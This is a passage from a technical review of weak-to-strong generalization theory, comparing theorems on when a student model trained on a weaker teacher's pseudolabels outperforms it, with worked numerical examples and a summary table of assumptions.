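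Among the safety classifiers, a lower flip rate did not always mean better accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos trained each classifier towards a shared target computed from its own scores on a set of paraphrases. When the target was the plain average, the classifiers usually had the fewest flips, but they drifted towards calling everything safe and their accuracy fell slightly. A more cautious target left more flips in most groups but raised accuracy by one to two points for the larger models. Greater consistency helped only when the labels it spread were good, which agrees with the theorems, so a flip rate alone cannot predict correction.

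A student that exceeds the permitted γ is also only weak evidence against the theorem's mechanism. In the fully connected class, the theorem guaranteed only an error below 10% for a student whose error must have been 0.3%. A student could easily exceed the limit and still correct its teacher's mistakes by spreading correct labels from good points to their neighbours.

To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune several students on the same weak labels, with consistency penalties of different strengths, and record which bad points each student gets right. They would then check how many of these repaired points are neighbours of good points where the student is both right and consistent. If most are, and if the number of repairs rises and falls with ρ, the theorem describes how the students repair bad points. If students repair isolated bad points just as often, they are getting the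 labels right some other way. The test needs true labels, a paraphrasing model and a few fine-tuning runs, all of which the film-review experiment already had.

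## Guarantees that do not assume consistency

A student can correct its teacher even if every input has an adversarial example, so correction doesn't require exact consistency.

Accuracy alone also guarantees some average consistency. If neighbours always have the same true label, a student that gives two of them different labels must be wrong on at least one. When all neighbourhoods are about equally probable, its average inconsistency γ is therefore at most twice its true error. A student with 2% error, for example, gives different labels to at most 4% of neighbouring pairs. So finding that accurate students are consistent doesn't show that consistency made them accurate.

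Several groups have proved, without assuming consistency, that a student can beat its teacher. Each proof needs another reason why the student doesn't copy the teacher's errors.

### The closest student to the teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict a number, such as a score for an essay. They measure error as the average squared difference from the true number. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions, which makes it the counterpart of the weak error. Their theorem is

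student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The student is the closest match to the teacher within some set of allowed students.
- The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed students is also allowed.
- The set contains the truth, a condition called realizability.

Training only the last linear layer of a pretrained network satisfies the convexity condition, because an average of two linear layers is a linear layer.

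Suppose two equally common inputs have feature values 1 and 2 and true scores 2 and 4. The teacher gives both a score of 5. The student multiplies the feature by a single weight, so it cannot give both inputs a score of 5. The weight that comes closest in squared error is 3, which gives scores of 3 and 6.

| | First input | Second input | Average squared difference from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
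| Truth | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Student | 3 | 6 | 2.5 |

The misfit is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and the student's error is exactly 5 − 2.5.

In the proof, the teacher, the student and the truth are three points, and the distance between any two is the root of their average squared difference. If the angle at the student were less than 90°, moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher. By convexity, the result would still be an allowed student, so the original wouldn't have been the closest one. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. For a linear layer the angle is exactly 90°, which is why the example gives an equality.

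The assumption here, in place of consistency, is that the set of allowed students contains the truth but not the teacher. If it contained the teacher, the student would copy it, and the misfit would be zero.

Perfectly consistent students are a special case. Suppose ten inputs are all neighbours with a true score of 1, and the teacher scores nine of them 1 and the other 0. The students that give all ten the same score form a convex set, and the one closest to the teacher gives 0.9. In mean squared error, the teacher's error is 0.1, the misfit is 0.09 and the student's error is 0.01. Rounding 0.9 to 1 then corrects the teacher's mistake.

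An engineer can make the set convex and measure the misfit without true labels, but needs true labels to check realizability. Without realizability, a large misfit can accompany a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. When Charikar and colleagues had the stronger model teach the weaker one, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost.

A guarantee is also possible when the truth is close to the set but not in it. By the same geometry, a student that is a linear layer trained on unlimited data is guaranteed to beat its teacher if the misfit is more than four times the error of the best allowed student.

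Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on three data sets of molecular properties, using a pretrained network as the student and eight smaller networks as teachers. The student's gain broadly followed the misfit, but the exact inequality failed. On one data set, the student's error, between 1.07 and 1.24, exceeded the bound by 0.04 to 0.17 for all eight teachers. On another, the bound was negative for four teachers, although a squared error cannot be negative. Charikar and colleagues attribute the negative bounds to the extra terms for imperfect realizability and limited data. The bound was still useful for choosing a student, since the student with the lowest bound also had the lowest error on two of the three data sets.

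The theorem is about scores, and a lower squared error doesn't guarantee fewer wrong labels. Suppose a teacher gives the right class a score of 0.51 on every input. It makes no mistakes, but its squared error is 0.24. A student that gives the right class 0.8 on 80% of inputs and 0.49 on the rest has a squared error of 0.084. This satisfies the theorem, but the student is wrong on a fifth of the inputs.

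### The average of many teachers

Classifiers usually output probabilities, which breaks the convexity condition because averaging the probabilities from two classifiers generally gives probabilities that no single classifier of that type can produce.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence and obeys a version of Pythagoras' theorem. They still needed realizability and, in the basic theorem, convexity. Their student approximates convexity by averaging many classifiers, for example 100, on top of the same pretrained network. Training must also minimise the divergence in the reverse of the usual direction, with the student's probabilities as the first argument.

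Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed both conditions. They treat the teacher as random, because a different training sample would have produced a different teacher. For squared error, averaged over all teachers and their students, they prove

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2D√(student's error).

Here D is the distance between the student and its "posterior mean teacher", the average of all the teachers that could have led to that student, weighted by how likely each one is.

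Suppose the true score of an input is 4, half of all teachers predict 4 and half predict 6, and the student predicts 5 whichever teacher it had. The student matches the average teacher, so D is zero. The teachers' average squared error is 2, the misfit is 1, and the student's squared error is 1. The gain holds only on average, because a student whose teacher predicted 4 is worse than its teacher.

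Instead of assuming consistency, these guarantees require the student to match the average teacher and differ from its own. Both conditions are necessary. A student that copies its teacher also has a D of zero, because only one teacher could have produced it, but its misfit is zero too.

This works only on errors that vary from teacher to teacher. The two-word teacher for film reviews is a fixed rule, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The inequality then reduces to the triangle inequality, which holds for any student and guarantees no correction. The expansion theorems can handle such a teacher because they rely on correct labels at neighbouring inputs instead of from other teachers.

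The posterior mean teacher generally can't be computed, but averaging the predictions of several teachers trained on separate data approximates it. Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and Qwen language models. Students trained on the averaged labels had a lower test loss than students with a single teacher, and this difference shrank as the students got larger. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how close an ordinary student comes to the average teacher.

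They also prove that D tends to zero in one example, where a very wide student has fewer pseudolabels than the input has dimensions. The student learns the teacher's weights only in the directions that its examples cover, so with half as many examples as dimensions, it drops half of the teacher's random variation. But the example assumes that the average teacher's predictions shrink to zero as the dimension grows, so almost everything a teacher predicts is noise, and reproducing less of it is bound to help.

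### Penalties on large weights

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained the teacher and the student by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true scores are a linear function of the input plus noise. The best penalty for the teacher here is the noise variance times the number of dimensions per labelled example. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, no ridge student can beat the teacher. If it is lower, a student with more pseudolabels than dimensions can always beat the teacher by using a small enough penalty. A student with fewer pseudolabels than dimensions needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

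Suppose the noise variance is 1, the true weights have a total squared length of 1, and the teacher has four labelled examples per dimension and no penalty. Its error, excluding the noise in the scores, is 1/3. A student with unlimited pseudolabels and a penalty of 1/3 learns the teacher's weights multiplied by 0.75, which lowers the error to 1/4. With the best penalty, 0.25, the teacher's own error would have been about 0.24.

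The student's penalty replaces the consistency assumption here. An engineer can test the teacher on held-out labelled data to check whether it was penalised too little, and if so could retrain it.

The example also shows that this result doesn't imply pseudolabel correction. Multiplying every weight by 0.75 doesn't change the sign of any prediction, so if the sign were the label, the student would repeat all of the teacher's mistakes, even though its squared error would be a quarter lower than the teacher's.

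Moniri and Hassani also prove that a student can beat a teacher trained with the best possible penalty if the student's pretrained features are roughly aligned with the truth. We can't know how closely they align without true labels.

### Stopping before the student copies

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. The teacher has a limited number of neurons and the best possible second-layer weights. The student has infinitely many neurons and could represent the teacher exactly, so the projection theorem would give it no gain.

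How much the student improves on the teacher depends on when training stops. The student starts at zero and learns smooth patterns in the teacher's predictions before more rapidly varying ones. If the truth is a smooth pattern, the student can learn it and stop before learning the patterns that contain most of the teacher's errors. A student that trains forever ends up with exactly the teacher's error.

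If the true function is a single pattern that the teacher can represent, stopping training at the right time makes the student's error proportional to the square of the teacher's. With errors scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, a teacher error of 1% would become 0.01%, up to a constant factor. For ReLU networks, the result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, and simulations support this.

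The best time to stop training the student depends on the truth, so an engineer without true labels has no direct way to find it. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with two patterns, one strong and one very faint, in which the student is already copying the teacher's errors on the strong pattern by the time it learns the faint one. The student's error is then at best about the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3. If part of the truth is beyond the teacher's capacity, no stopping time gives more than a constant-factor improvement.

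In this model, no stopping time can bring the student's error below the square of the teacher's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for a broad class of learning rules, even with pretrained features. The student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does. But in co-training, a teacher that is wrong on 20% of inputs can have a perfect student. The example of the ten neighbouring inputs explains the difference. The consistent student's squared error there is 0.01, exactly the square of its teacher's 0.1, and rounding its score to a label removes the remaining error.

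Early stopping can also correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a classifier of simplified images made of three patches, two with patterns that indicate the class and one with noise. Some patterns are easy and others hard, and the linear teacher can only guess on images that contain only hard patterns. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error on new images while it still disagrees with many pseudolabels. In experiments, training the student until it fitted every pseudolabel brought its error back close to the teacher's.

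With less data, the student can fit all the pseudolabels by memorising the noise in the mislabelled training images and still be almost always right on new images. Both results require enough images that contain easy and hard patterns together, similar to the "overlap" points that can produce expansion.

### What each theorem assumes

| Theorem | Error measure | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the student |
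|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Wrong labels | Expansion | Consistent at most inputs |
| Charikar and colleagues | Squared error | None beyond realizability | Closest match to the teacher in a convex set |
| Xu and colleagues | Squared error or cross-entropy | None | Close to the average teacher but not to its own |
| Moniri and Hassani, basic result | Squared error | Gaussian inputs, linear truth | Penalty that makes up for the teacher's |
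| Oliveira and Paquette | Squared error | Inputs uniform on a sphere, truth made of smooth patterns | Very wide, stopped at the right time |
| Oh and colleagues, plentiful data | Wrong labels | Enough images with both kinds of pattern | Two-layer network, stopped early |

The theorems without expansion do not need neighbouring inputs to share a label, but most replace this with an assumption about the ground truth that is just as hard to check. An engineer can measure consistency without true labels, but not expansion. Four of these theorems concern squared error or cross-entropy, which can fall even when no label is corrected. Only the theorem by Oh and colleagues guarantees that labels are corrected, and it covers one simple kind of image and network.

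Students in these models can therefore improve without anyone assuming or enforcing consistency between neighbours. These results don't establish whether the same is true of large fine-tuned networks. The projection and ridge results cover students that train a linear layer on fixed features, but Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues got much larger gains by updating the features as well. Xu and colleagues allow students that update their features, but acknowledge that existing theory doesn't explain quantitatively how pre-training shapes those students.

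*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, for a linear student and teacher of the same type, the student can improve when it has a moderate number of pseudolabels and get worse when it has too many. It cites a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which extra pseudolabels eventually removed the gain. These results fit the explanation that a student improves because it lacks the data or time to copy its teacher. But extra pseudolabels could also make a student less consistent, so the results are compatible with the expansion theorems too. Measuring the student's inconsistency at each number of pseudolabels would help separate the two explanations.
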